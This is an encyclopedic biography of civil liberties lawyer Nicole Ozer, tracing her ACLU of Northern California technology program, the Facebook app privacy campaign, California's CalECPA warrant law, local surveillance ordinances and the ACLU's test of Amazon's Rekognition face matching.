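# Nicole Ozer: civil liberties lawyer and founding director of the ACLU of Northern California's technology program

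## Education, early career and the ACLU technology program

Nicole Ozer is an American lawyer who works on privacy, surveillance, online speech and artificial intelligence. She has been executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, since June 2026, according to its page *Nicole Ozer*. She spent most of her career at the ACLU of Northern California, the regional affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, where she was founding director of the Technology and Civil Liberties Program from 2004 to 2025. There she worked on a state law that requires police to get a warrant for electronic data, on local surveillance laws and on a campaign against face recognition. She opened a research center at UC Law San Francisco between leaving the ACLU and joining EFF.

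In the summer of 1993, Ozer served in the pilot of AmeriCorps, the federal community service program, according to the ACLU of Northern California's staff page *Nicole Ozer*. She earned a bachelor's degree in American studies from Amherst College in 1997, with concentrations in Black studies and sociology, and a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley in 2003, with a certificate in law and technology; both dates come from UC Law San Francisco. She also studied comparative civil rights history at the University of Cape Town in South Africa. Her only job in private practice was as an intellectual property lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, a large San Francisco firm. If she started there after law school, she cannot have stayed long, because she was at the ACLU by the end of 2004.

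### A technology lawyer at the ACLU

The ACLU defends constitutional rights across the United States through lawsuits, lobbying and public campaigns. Its Northern California affiliate dates from the San Francisco general strike of 1934 and has its own staff, members and cases. In 2004 it had 48,000 members, more than any other affiliate, according to *Annual Report 2004* (Gebroe, 2005). Thousands had joined that year to protest the Bush administration's record on civil liberties. The affiliate used the growth to open an office in San Jose and hire a third full-time lobbyist in the state capital, a lawyer to work on ending the death penalty and another to work on technology.

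Ozer became Civil Liberties and Technology Policy Director, covering issues from public surveillance to internet privacy. The affiliate had already worked on technology cases, but nobody on its staff had done so full time. That same year, its lawyers had joined a court brief defending file-sharing software and, with EFF, filed another in support of a woman who was sued by the target of an essay she had reposted online.

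Her first known fight began within months, at an elementary school in Sutter, a small rural town in Northern California. The school made children as young as five wear badges with radio frequency identification (RFID) tags, chips that transmit a stored number to a nearby reader. Ozer wrote in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU News* (2005) that when a child walked through a classroom or bathroom door, the chip sent its number to a school server, which logged the movement. The school hoped to save a few minutes a week on taking attendance, and it stood to earn royalties if the company sold the product elsewhere. It had not discussed any of this with parents. In February 2005, parents and civil liberties groups wrote to the school board. The ACLU's *Parents and Civil Liberties Groups Urge Northern California School District to Terminate Use of Tracking Devices* quoted two of the parents,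 Jeffrey and Michele Tatro: "Our children are not pieces of inventory." The program had ended by spring.

The Tatros and Ozer then backed a bill in the legislature to keep such tags out of identity documents issued by public bodies, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Legislation Would Ban Tracking Devices in Public ID Documents*. In August 2006, lawmakers passed a milder version that required privacy and security protections for tags in government IDs. It cleared the Assembly by 49 votes to 26 and the Senate by 30 to 7, according to the ACLU's *Landmark Privacy Bill Wins Bipartisan Support From California Lawmakers* (2006). The bill then went to Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger. By that point the program had worked on it for two years, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Video Surveillance Creeping Into More Cities*, a post on the program's new blog.

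Much of the program's other early output was research. In 2007 Ozer and Mark Schlosberg, the affiliate's police practices director, published a report on the spread of video surveillance in California cities. She wrote law review articles on RFID and on city wireless networks, and in 2010 the program issued papers on cloud computing, digital books and location services. A guide for companies, *Privacy and Free Speech: It's Good for Business*, went through three editions between 2009 and 2016. It used dozens of case studies of firms such as Google, Yahoo and AT&T to make a commercial argument for protecting both. Ozer said in *ACLU of Northern California Releases New Publication* that firms that leave out safeguards often later face bad publicity, lawsuits and government investigations.

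The single post grew into a statewide team, and from September 2019 to August 2020 Ozer also served as the affiliate's interim legal and policy director. UC Law San Francisco's *National Leader in Constitutional Rights and Technology Nicole Ozer Directs UC Law* credits her with taking the program from "an idea on paper" to a national model. This praise comes from her new employer, but the 2004 record broadly supports the description of the program's beginnings.

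### Integrated advocacy and the Facebook campaign

Ozer calls her way of working integrated advocacy, a term she did not coin. Bernholz, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Advocacy*, describe the term as already spreading among nonprofits. They use it for an approach that considers every available strategy for change and combines them, at the same time or one after another. The strategies they list include research and investigations, lawsuits, legislation and electoral work, organizing, pressure on companies, public education and press work. One organization can do all of this, or several partners can divide it up, over a few weeks or over decades.

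This definition is loose enough that many ordinary campaigns would meet it. The report, which Ozer helped write as a fellow at Stanford University, draws on 31 interviews and a dozen focus groups and workshops, with participants skewed toward people who were already engaged. It is good evidence of what advocates want but much weaker evidence that combining strategies works better than picking one. Following a single campaign helps in assessing that claim, and the best documented is Demand Your dotRights, an online privacy campaign that Ozer began developing in 2008 and the affiliate launched in 2009.

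In *Putting Online Privacy Above the Fold*, Ozer (2012) asks why no mass movement for online privacy had formed, even though Americans had told pollsters for years that they cared about it. In a 2008 Consumers Union survey, 93 percent said internet companies should always ask permission before using personal information. She explains that companies know far more than users do about where data goes. People also overrate a service because it is free, and they have trouble weighing a harm that may come years later, if at all. Many, she adds, feel they have nothing to hide.

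To get past this, she drew on the environmental movement, which had taught people to connect their own trash and drinking water with a distant, diffuse problem and had given them small things to do about it. The campaign applied the same approach to data, using terms like "digital footprints" and "data ecosystem" and asking people to sign petitions and email companies. It used bright yellow instead of the dark colors usual in surveillance campaigns. Part of the development money came from *cy pres* funds, sums left over from class action settlements that courts give to charitable causes.

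Its main target was Facebook. In 2007 the company had opened its site to outside developers, whose apps could read almost everything in the profiles of their users and their users' friends, even if the apps didn't need it. A trivia quiz could access photos, events, and political and religious views. By October 2007, University of Virginia researchers Adrienne Felt and David Evans were comparing the data apps needed with the data they could access. When a law school clinic at the University of Ottawa filed a complaint with Canada's privacy commissioner in May 2008, most users still didn't know apps had this access.

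In June 2009, Ozer explained the problem with Facebook quizzes in *Quiz*, which she wrote as a mock quiz (Ozer, 2009). The ACLU of Northern California then built a working version as a Facebook app. It displayed data from the user's own profile to show what any other quiz could take. More than 180,000 people took the quiz, and more than 100,000 signed the accompanying petition.

On August 27, 2009, Facebook announced that apps would have to specify the information they wanted and would get nothing else that was not already public. It made the new system compulsory for existing apps from June 2010. The announcement came at the end of an investigation that the Canadian commissioner had been running for more than a year, and only a day after the earliest press report on the quiz that Ozer cites. The ACLU's petition could hardly have produced the promise overnight, though it may have made it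 harder for Facebook to weaken. Ozer also credits the regulator, the press, the researchers and the company's own interests, since Facebook was about to launch a currency for use inside apps and needed people to trust them. In her account, the ACLU filed no lawsuit but brought the issue to a wider audience.

The fix was also incomplete. The last of the Canadian commissioner's four recommendations was a ban on disclosing the data of people who had not added the app themselves, but Facebook did not go that far. If a person's friend ran an app and accepted its terms, the app could still collect that person's information without their knowledge. Ozer's program called this the "app gap", and in June 2010 ten privacy organizations, including the ACLU affiliate and EFF, asked Facebook in an open letter to close it. The commissioner nevertheless accepted Facebook's changes as reasonable in September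 2010, while asking for better oversight of developers.

Facebook did so only in 2015, too late to stop Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, from obtaining data that a personality quiz had gathered through this same gap. The public learned of this in March 2018. Chris Conley, a lawyer in Ozer's program, explained in *After the Facebook Privacy Debacle, It's Time for Clear Steps to Protect Users* (2018) that about 270,000 people had used the quiz, which reached some 50 million through their friends lists. Facebook later raised the number to 87 million, according to Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of 50 million Facebook profiles*. Conley pointed out that the ACLU had warned of this problem in 2009, and that Facebook still passed users' names and profile pictures to their friends' apps unless the users gave up apps altogether.

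The method had a mixed result here. The campaigners understood the flaw correctly, explained it to a large audience and got half of it fixed, but the scandal arose from the half that remained. The campaign had a clearer success in helping to pass the California Reader Privacy Act of 2011, which protects records of what people read, including digital books, and requires providers to publish a report when they disclose the records of more than 30 users. The national ACLU also adopted the campaign as one of the main ways it carried out its own digital work.

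Ozer reports that more than 260,000 people used the campaign's materials in its first three years. The figure comes from the campaign's own usage statistics, and the Facebook quiz accounts for more than two thirds of it, so it reflects the popularity of one app more than the growth of a lasting movement. For the next stage, she proposed making companies show each person what data they collect about them, how long they keep it and who else gets it. She expected people who could see this to demand better protection.

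The program also worked on content moderation, the removal of posts and accounts that break a site's rules. In February 2018 a small group of advocates and academics met during a conference on the subject in Santa Clara, California. In May they published the Santa Clara Principles (2018), asking companies to publish figures on their removals, tell users why they have lost a post or account, and offer an appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation lists four organizations and four academics as participants. One of the organizations is the ACLU's Northern California foundation, but the list includes no individual from it. UC Law San Francisco credits Ozer with helping to craft the principles, but her contribution is hard to separate from the group's. A wider set of organizations, including Access Now and the Brennan Center for Justice, wrote a second version and stated in New America's *The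 Santa Clara Principles 2.0* that they did not mean it as a template for regulation.

### Colleagues and the program after Ozer

Matt Cagle, one of the program's lawyers and a Stanford law graduate, came from BlurryEdge Strategies, a small practice that advised startups on privacy and free speech. He had drafted terms of service there and answered government demands for user data, so he knew the company side of the problems he later worked on. Stanford Law School's *Matt Cagle* credits him with leading the campaign for San Francisco's ban on government face recognition, and with public records investigations into the software that police used to watch social media. In 2016 the ACLU in California found that Geofeedia, a company that made such software, was exploiting Facebook's developer access to monitor Black Lives Matter activists. After months of pressure from the ACLU and two racial justice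 groups, the Center for Media Justice and Color of Change, Facebook prohibited the use of its data for surveillance tools.

Cagle also litigates. In *Lagleva v. Doyle*, he helped win a settlement that bars a sheriff from sharing license plate reader data on drivers' locations with federal immigration authorities and other outside agencies. He was the program's interim director from November 2023 to February 2024.

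Jacob Snow has a physics degree from Berkeley and a law degree from Georgetown. He clerked for a federal judge and litigated patents at the law firm Orrick, where he was on a trial team that persuaded a jury to invalidate a set of patents on online backup. He then moved to the San Francisco office of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, where he worked on false advertising and health care mergers and competition. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Jacob Snow*, he is now a senior staff attorney there, working on consumer privacy, surveillance and online speech.

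The program no longer exists under its old name. By 2026 Harvard Kennedy School, where Cagle has a project on how governments adopt AI, lists him in the affiliate's "Democracy, Speech & Technology" program. Its director is Angélica Salceda, a former staff attorney who worked on immigrants' rights, open government and voting rights, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Angélica Salceda*. The technology program seems to have merged with the Democracy & Civic Engagement program, which was separate while Ozer was on the staff and covered free speech, government transparency and voting rights. Salceda's team now handles those subjects, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Nick Hidalgo* shows that its lawyers also cover privacy and surveillance.

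### Honors

In a 2025 resolution, members of the California Senate commended Ozer's work on civil liberties in the digital world. Her other honors, which lack firm dates, include the Fearless Advocate Award from the American Constitution Society, a progressive lawyers' network; the Privacy Award from the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology; the James Madison Freedom of Information Award from the Society of Professional Journalists; and the Young Bear Award from the University of California, Berkeley.

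The *Daily Journal*, a California legal newspaper, named Ozer a top artificial intelligence lawyer, and *San Jose Magazine* included her in a list of 20 "Women Making a Mark" in Silicon Valley. She has twice been named a Woman Leader in Tech Law. The ACLU of Northern California says the honor came from *The Recorder*, another legal newspaper, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation says it came from the California Legal Awards. *The Recorder* also named the ACLU program a finalist for technology litigation department of the year.

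## The California warrant law for electronic data

The best-known law from Ozer's years at the ACLU is the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015, or CalECPA. It generally requires state and local officials to get a warrant before they search a phone or make a technology company hand over someone's messages or location records. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed in 1986 before the World Wide Web existed, let police get the contents of electronic messages without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Most states, including California, adopted the same rule, as EFF explained in 2013.

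In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that people reasonably expect their email to be private, so the government violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, if it gets email without a warrant. Many large technology companies then began insisting on warrants, but the ruling did not bind California's courts. California had no single rule for all electronic data. It required warrants in scattered situations, such as when its police wanted data from an out-of-state company, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2015).

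### The Reader Privacy Act

Ozer and her allies first won a narrower law, the Reader Privacy Act. Ozer (September 2011) warned in *Reader Privacy Act Heads to Governor's Desk!* that digital book services could record which books people browsed, how long they viewed each page and what notes they made in the margins. Police or the other side in a divorce or custody case might want those records.

California's *SB 602* (2011) covers printed, audio and electronic books, but not magazines or newspapers. It protects any information that connects a person to a book or to their use of a commercial service that mainly sells, rents or lends books. General stores are exempt if books make up no more than 2 percent of their sales.

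Under this law, police need a court order that campaigners call a "super warrant". An ordinary warrant requires probable cause, meaning facts that would make a careful person strongly suspect a crime. For reading records, the judge must also find that police have a compelling interest in the information and cannot get it in a less intrusive way. The bookseller must receive notice of the request beforehand so it can contest the order in court. Police must also notify the reader when they carry out the order, unless a judge allows a delay of up to 90 days.

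Private litigants and other government agencies must also show a compelling interest, and the reader then gets at least 35 days to object. A bookseller can still disclose records if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, or if the records are evidence of a crime against the bookseller or the reader. Courts cannot admit unlawfully obtained records in civil or administrative cases, but the act has no such rule for criminal trials.

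Senator Leland Yee wrote the bill, the ACLU and EFF sponsored it, and Google supported it. UC Law San Francisco calls Ozer's role "instrumental," and EFF credits her with helping its staff craft the law. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in October 2011. A law professor soon objected that it might impose unexpected duties on bloggers, according to MediaPost's *New California Privacy Bill Raises Questions About Bloggers*. The law's definition of a book is broad enough to include electronic content organized like one, but the law would cover a blog only if the blog also counted as a commercial book service.

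### What CalECPA requires

CalECPA applies to far more than books. The California Legislature's *SB 178* (2015), the bill that created it, protects the contents of messages and almost all information about them, including who sent and received them, when, from where and from which internet address. It also protects anything stored on a device or generated by using it, including the device's current and past locations.

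Officials need a warrant to make a communications company produce this information, to make anyone except the device's rightful holder produce it, or to get into the device themselves. They can also use a wiretap order or, for reading records, an order under the Reader Privacy Act. A subpoena, a legal demand that does not require probable cause, is enough only outside criminal investigations, but police can still use one to get basic subscriber information, such as the name, address and phone number on an account. They can search a device without a warrant if its holder consents, if they believe in good faith that someone's life or physical safety is in danger, or if they are trying to find the owner of a lost phone.

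If detectives investigating burglaries want a phone's location history for March from the company that stores it, they must give a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause to believe the records contain evidence of the burglaries. The warrant must specify the dates and, where appropriate and reasonable, the account, the service and the type of data. A warrant for location records from March 1 to 31 would not cover the owner's messages or the phone's location in April.

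The company then sends the records with an affidavit confirming that they are authentic. If the records also show visits to a clinic or a church unrelated to the burglaries, the police must seal that information, and they need another court order to look at it again, use it or share it. The judge can also order the police to destroy it when the investigation ends.

The detectives must notify the phone's owner when they carry out the warrant, enclosing a copy and describing the investigation. They can ask for a delay of up to 90 days, and for extensions, if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or seriously harm the investigation. When the delay ends, they must also give the owner a copy or summary of the data.

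In a kidnapping, the company could give police the location data immediately. Under the 2015 text, the police then had three days to ask a court to approve it. If the judge found there had been no emergency, the police had to destroy the data.

If the detectives in the burglary case ignored these rules, a defendant could ask the court to keep the records out of evidence. The phone's owner or the company could ask a judge to cancel an unlawful warrant, and the state attorney general could sue the agency to make it comply.

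When police have no suspect, they sometimes send a company a "geofence" demand to identify everyone who was in a particular area, or a similar demand to identify everyone who searched for a particular word. CalECPA does not expressly ban either kind of demand, since a warrant has to name target individuals only where that is "appropriate and reasonable". If police have no identified target, they report the search to the state Department of Justice, which publishes the report. The ACLU of Northern California's guide to the law, *California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA)*, calls these demands dragnets and urges companies to avoid facilitating them, as it says Google has done.

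### Three vetoes and a coalition

Brown vetoed three earlier bills that addressed some of the same issues. The first, in 2011, would have required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, reversing a California Supreme Court decision. In his veto message, *SB 914*, Brown (2011) argued that courts were better suited to settle such complex, case-specific questions.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU sponsored the second bill, which required a warrant for location information. It passed the Assembly 63 to 11 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Brown was not convinced it struck the right balance between police needs and privacy, and instead signed a rival bill from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office. The EFF complained that the rival bill allowed police to apply for a warrant before attaching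 a GPS tracker but did not require them to.

The third bill, in 2013, covered the contents of email and other messages. In *SB 467*, Brown (2013) wrote that police already got warrants in the vast majority of cases, and that the bill's notice requirements went beyond federal law and could impede investigations. EFF, which had sponsored the bill, replied that the bill would have let courts delay notice for 90 days at a time, as federal law did.

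In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court settled the question that Brown had wanted to leave to judges, holding unanimously that police must generally get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. In February 2015, Senator Mark Leno, a San Francisco Democrat who had written the 2012 location bill, introduced SB 178 with Republican Senator Joel Anderson.

UC Law San Francisco credits Ozer with leading a coalition of 50 civil rights groups, technology companies and academics in support of the law. The ACLU affiliate's guide lists 47 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the California Chamber of Commerce, Color of Change, the state's public defenders and the San Diego Police Officers Association. The list also includes Facebook, six years after Ozer's quiz campaign against it. Companies had been targets of her integrated advocacy in that campaign, but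 they were useful allies on this law and had their own reasons to join. The law gave them a clear answer to government demands and protected them from lawsuits when they complied with a valid order.

EFF was a partner in the campaign and a formal sponsor of the bill. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists EFF and the California Newspaper Publishers Association as co-sponsors, while the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Bill Analysis* (2015) from September lists the ACLU and the publishers' association. EFF writes that Ozer "spearheaded" the law's passage while working with EFF, so a campaign partner, as well as her employers, credits her with leading the effort.

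The state's district attorneys and sheriffs opposed the bill at first. It also needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature, which the California constitution requires for any law that keeps relevant evidence out of criminal trials. Lawmakers heard that notifying people could cost police a significant amount, and that the state Department of Justice alone might need more than $300,000.

The Assembly weakened several of the bill's provisions over the summer. Earlier versions limited a warrant to the information necessary for its purpose. The final version requires a warrant to describe specifically what police may take, and requires police to seal anything unrelated. Lawmakers also dropped an automatic ban on unlawfully obtained evidence, so people in a case have to ask for it to be suppressed. They confirmed that police could keep using subpoenas to get subscriber information. On August 31,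 Hoffman (2015) wrote in *SB 178* that the California District Attorneys Association was withdrawing its opposition, and thanked Leno for working on its concerns.

The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in June. The Assembly passed an amended version 57 to 13 in September, the Senate agreed to the changes 34 to 4, and Brown signed it on October 8, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015). The final text still required police to notify the people they searched, the requirement Brown had cited when he objected in 2013. The *Riley* decision and the prosecutors' change of position probably did more to persuade him to sign than any loosening of that requirement.

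### Amendments and objections since 2016

CalECPA took effect on January 1, 2016, and lawmakers began amending it that year. Police no longer need a warrant to locate a phone that has called 911, or to search a device seized from someone on parole or from someone on probation whose conditions clearly allow electronic searches. Judges can approve a warrant to search a device without setting a time period, and police have three court days, instead of three calendar days, to seek approval after an emergency. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 358* (2025) reproduces the law as it then stood, including these changes. The changes weaken the original protections, especially for people under court supervision, but leave the general warrant rule in place.

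The California Legislature extended protection in 2022 with *Penal Code section 1546.5*, which bars California companies from complying with another state's warrant or subpoena if they know, or should know, that it concerns certain activities that are lawful in California. Since January 2026, those activities have included legally protected health care.

In *People v. Clymer* (2024), a state appeals court considered the search of a dead man's iPhone and iPad. His parents had given police the passcode and urged them to find out what had happened to him. The court held that police did not need a warrant because the parents were "authorized possessors" of the devices and had consented to the search, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 358* (2025).

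That committee was examining a bill from the San Diego County District Attorney that would have let police search a hidden camera or tracker without a warrant, with the consent of the person who found it in their home, car or belongings. Prosecutors argued that CalECPA put the privacy of stalkers above that of their victims. They pointed out that parents who find a guest's spy camera in their children's bathroom cannot consent to a search of it under the existing rules, because the camera is not theirs. Prosecutors also feared that a culprit might erase the evidence remotely. Some devices restart automatically after as little as 72 hours, which can make the data much harder to extract.

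The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 358* (2025) quotes the ACLU's answer that police can get a warrant in as little as 15 minutes and can search first in an emergency. The district attorney's office said getting a warrant can take from an hour to 30 days. Opponents added that police can block remote erasure by removing the battery or putting the device in a container that stops radio signals. The prosecutors' examples show that victims cannot authorize a search themselves, but not that police are unable to get a warrant. The bill passed the Assembly 63 to 1, and senators then added a requirement to seek court approval after a search. A Senate committee shelved the bill in August 2025.

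### AI prompts and the limits of the law

In *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, a fall 2026 article for a magazine of the teachers' union AFT, Ozer lists "AI prompts" among the communications that California agencies need a warrant to demand. The statute does not mention AI, and her article cites no court ruling on the point, but her reading fits the text well. The law defines an electronic communication as any transfer of writing, images or data by wire or radio, and a prompt typed into a chatbot is writing sent to a company's computers. A copy saved on the user's phone would also count as device information.

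UC Law San Francisco and EFF both call CalECPA the nation's strongest electronic surveillance law. Both have employed Ozer, EFF sponsored the bill, and neither compares state laws to support the claim. CalECPA binds only California's state and local agencies. The FBI and federal immigration authorities still operate under the 1986 act. Ozer writes that Congress has never meaningfully updated that act. She reports that in the first half of 2025, American authorities asked Meta for information on more than 149,000 accounts and Google for information on more than 120,000.

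CalECPA's warrant rule does not appear to cover data that agencies buy. The law restricts officials who compel a company to disclose data or who get into a device. An agency does neither when it buys location records from a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. Many phone apps sell their users' locations, and Ozer writes that the US government regularly buys access to what brokers collect.

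## Local surveillance laws and the campaign against face recognition

CalECPA governs how police get data from phones and technology companies, but it does not cover the cameras, license plate readers and drones that agencies buy to watch public places. To regulate these, Ozer's program turned to city councils and county boards, which control local budgets, and wrote a model law for them to pass.

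Federal grants paid for much of this equipment, so police could often acquire it without local debate. Between June and November 2014, the state's ACLU affiliates, working as the ACLU of California (2015), searched thousands of public records to see how often that happened. They found that only 15 percent of communities had publicly debated their purchases, and that one surveillance program in five had a policy against misuse. The survey could have missed debates and policies that left no public record.

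### The model ordinance

The affiliates published their model law in November 2014, at the back of the ACLU of California's *Making Smart Decisions About Surveillance*, a guide for local officials. EFF credits Ozer with creating the model, but the guide lists seven authors, including Ozer, Cagle and Conley, so she probably shared the drafting. Seattle had already passed a law in 2013 that required council approval for surveillance equipment, though months after it took effect the police had submitted nothing for approval.

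Under the model, a police department that wants license plate readers needs the council's approval before it applies for a grant to buy them. The department must give the council an impact report and a draft use policy at least 45 days before a public hearing, and the council must publish both at least 30 days before the hearing. The impact report describes how the readers work, where they would go, how much crime there is in those places, what the system would cost to buy and run, and how it could affect civil liberties. The use policy sets binding rules on who can search the records and why, how long the department keeps them, and which other agencies can see them.

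The council can approve the readers only if it finds that their benefits outweigh their costs and that the proposal will safeguard civil rights. The police have to return to the council before using them for a new purpose or in a new place.

Every year the department reports on how it used the readers, whether they worked, what they cost, who received the data and what complaints came in. The council then weighs the benefits and costs again, and can order changes or end the program. Older equipment goes through the same process. The department has 90 days to submit a policy for it, and must stop using it if the council has not approved the policy within another 60 days.

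Anyone can sue over a violation, and the agency pays the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins. An official who deliberately or recklessly breaks the law commits a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

### Santa Clara County

Two local politicians planned to introduce the model within weeks, according to the ACLU of Southern California's *ACLU launches CA campaign to curb surveillance*. One was Joe Simitian, a supervisor in Santa Clara County, which includes much of Silicon Valley. He worked on it for about 18 months. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Santa Clara County Passes Landmark Law to Shut Down Secret Surveillance*, Ozer said two local episodes had helped the case: San Jose's secret purchase of a drone and the county sheriff's attempt to quietly buy a cell phone tracking device.

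Sheriff Laurie Smith called the ordinance "onerous" and worried that the paperwork would keep her office from adopting useful tools, according to Palo Alto Online's *County cracks down on police surveillance technology* (2016). District Attorney Jeff Rosen objected that the definition of surveillance technology was too vague. His deputy said the definition would cover things nobody thinks of as surveillance, although the ordinance exempts word processors, web filters and other office tools.

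Rosen also argued that the board had no authority to pass the law. A law firm that reviewed it at his office's request largely agreed, concluding that supervisors control the budget but not criminal investigations. The county's lawyer considered the ordinance defensible. The board approved it 5 to 0 on June 7, 2016, and it took effect on July 21.

Santa Clara County's *Surveillance-Technology and Community-Safety* (2016) reflects the prosecutors' legal argument by repeating a state law that forbids the board to obstruct investigations by the sheriff or district attorney. If a board vote would obstruct an investigation, supervisors can only receive and discuss the plans. The sheriff and district attorney can also use new equipment in a life-threatening emergency and report it up to 90 days afterward. Ozer's announcement described the emergency exception as narrow and did not mention the limit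 on board votes.

Enforcement is also weaker than in the model. A resident must give the county 90 days to fix a violation before suing, and can recover legal fees only if officials acted arbitrarily, up to a limit of $7,500. The law applies to county departments but not to the police forces of the county's cities.

The board has still used its authority over equipment the sheriff uses. It later stopped using Flock Safety license plate cameras while the county reviewed its policies on them, according to ABC7 News' *Santa Clara County to stop using Flock Safety cameras in several cities*. The decision affected Saratoga, Cupertino and Los Altos Hills, which the sheriff polices. Officials in nearby Mountain View had alleged that state and federal agencies accessed Flock data without consent.

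### How far the laws spread and whether agencies comply

In September 2016 the national ACLU began Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a campaign for similar laws in eleven cities. EFF writes that Ozer's model "inspired 25 laws" protecting more than 17 million people, a figure that also appears in her biographies. The ACLU has counted 24 jurisdictions and more than 18 million people. The ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* put the number of jurisdictions at 26 in March 2026.

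In *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, the privacy group Restore the Fourth, which campaigned for several of the laws, lists 19 places that have one. Other groups also include Madison, St. Louis and San Diego, which brings the total to 22. A figure of about 25 is therefore plausible, but "inspired" is a loose description, since Restore the Fourth reports that New Orleans and Nashville wrote their laws independently. New York City accounts for about half of the 17 million people, and its council can make the police disclose their surveillance tools but cannot reject the tools.

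In the best independent check on compliance, *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (2020), the law professor Mailyn Fidler found active oversight in seven places and none in four. Two laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify what Nashville had done. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest. The inactive places were mostly small and may not have bought any surveillance technology. Eight of the 14 laws let residents sue in some form, but only three banned the nondisclosure agreements that vendors use to keep their products secret.

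By January 2022, officials under California's seven surveillance ordinances had permanently rejected only one proposal and had never ordered an agency to stop using existing equipment, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022). The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which wants to abolish police surveillance, argues that such laws let police get whatever they want by completing a checklist.

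However, the count of rejections leaves out proposals that police drop or never make. Restore the Fourth reports that the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned partnership between police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. In neighboring Somerville, police withdrew requests for license plate readers and video analysis software after councilors objected.

Even in places that strongly support these laws, agencies have ignored parts of them. Brian Hofer, chair of Oakland's privacy commission, sued the city and its police in September 2021 over alleged violations, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model, some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is working* (2021). He sued as an individual and as head of the nonprofit Secure Justice, under a provision of the ordinance that lets anyone sue.

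San Francisco passed its surveillance law in 2019. The Office of the Controller's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) reports that 31 technologies already in use when the law passed still had no approved policy. The police department owned 22 of them. The city had approved 53 policies by August 2024, but had assigned one full-time employee to run the whole system. Some annual reports contained almost no information. In its report on drones, the fire department wrote only that it had used them "according to policy."

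The auditors also thought the law wasted effort, because a device that anonymously counts park visitors goes through the same process as a drone. They recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk, as San Jose does. The Board of Supervisors disagreed, saying that city staff already did this in practice. The audit lends some support to the sheriff's complaint about paperwork in Santa Clara County, though it also criticizes the exemptions for law enforcement agencies.

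A statewide version, SB 1186, failed. *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology* argues that law enforcement groups used the legal point about sheriffs' independence to hide a broader dislike of civilian oversight. San Diego later cut many of the disclosure rules from its ordinance, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Ozer's program became more skeptical of surveillance technology. Its 2014 guide was meant to help communities decide whether surveillance made sense, while the ACLU of Northern California's *Seeing Through Surveillance* (2024) starts from the position that decades of surveillance have not made people safer.

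### Social media monitoring

Cagle's public records investigation in 2016 found that California police had quietly bought software, including Geofeedia's, that searches social media posts by keyword and location. The ordinances were meant to expose such purchases. Geofeedia had also offered its product to Seattle's police in 2014 as a means of "perpetual monitoring". The department bought it in secret and later conceded that doing so may have broken the city's 2013 law.

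Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access to their data in September and October 2016. Facebook introduced a wider ban on using its data for surveillance tools in March 2017. The ACLU of Northern California credits Cagle with the investigation that prompted these changes, and EFF credits Ozer with developing the longer campaigns to change company policies. The changes covered every user of those platforms, which no city ordinance could have done. But a platform can only cut off software that depends on its cooperation. The 2025 San Francisco audit lists web-scraping tools, which copy material directly from websites, among the police department's technologies.

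### Amazon's Rekognition

The program's next big records investigation concerned Rekognition, an Amazon service that analyzes images and can search a collection of photos for a particular face. In May 2018 Cagle and Ozer published documents showing that Amazon was marketing Rekognition to police. Its customers included the city of Orlando and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The ACLU of Northern California credits Cagle with the investigation.

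Two months later the program published a test of the software. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) described how the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for all 535 members of Congress. The test cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

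Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, or about 5 percent, with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of the 28 were people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. It misidentified roughly one in ten members of color and one in 25 white members. Six of those misidentified, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus. Lewis and Representative Jimmy Gomez wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that day to demand a meeting, according to the ACLU.

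Amazon objected to the ACLU's confidence threshold. Rekognition scores how alike two faces are and reports a match only if the score reaches a threshold that the customer can choose. The ACLU had left it at the default of 80 percent. An Amazon spokesperson called that fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals," but said the company guided police to use at least 95 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, then recommended 99 percent. Amazon repeated the test with a larger set of photos and reported no false matches.

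The ACLU replied that a higher threshold would not remove the danger of giving governments this technology. It had also used the default setting. Customers did not have to follow Amazon's advice, and the Washington County sheriff's office later said it did not set a threshold.

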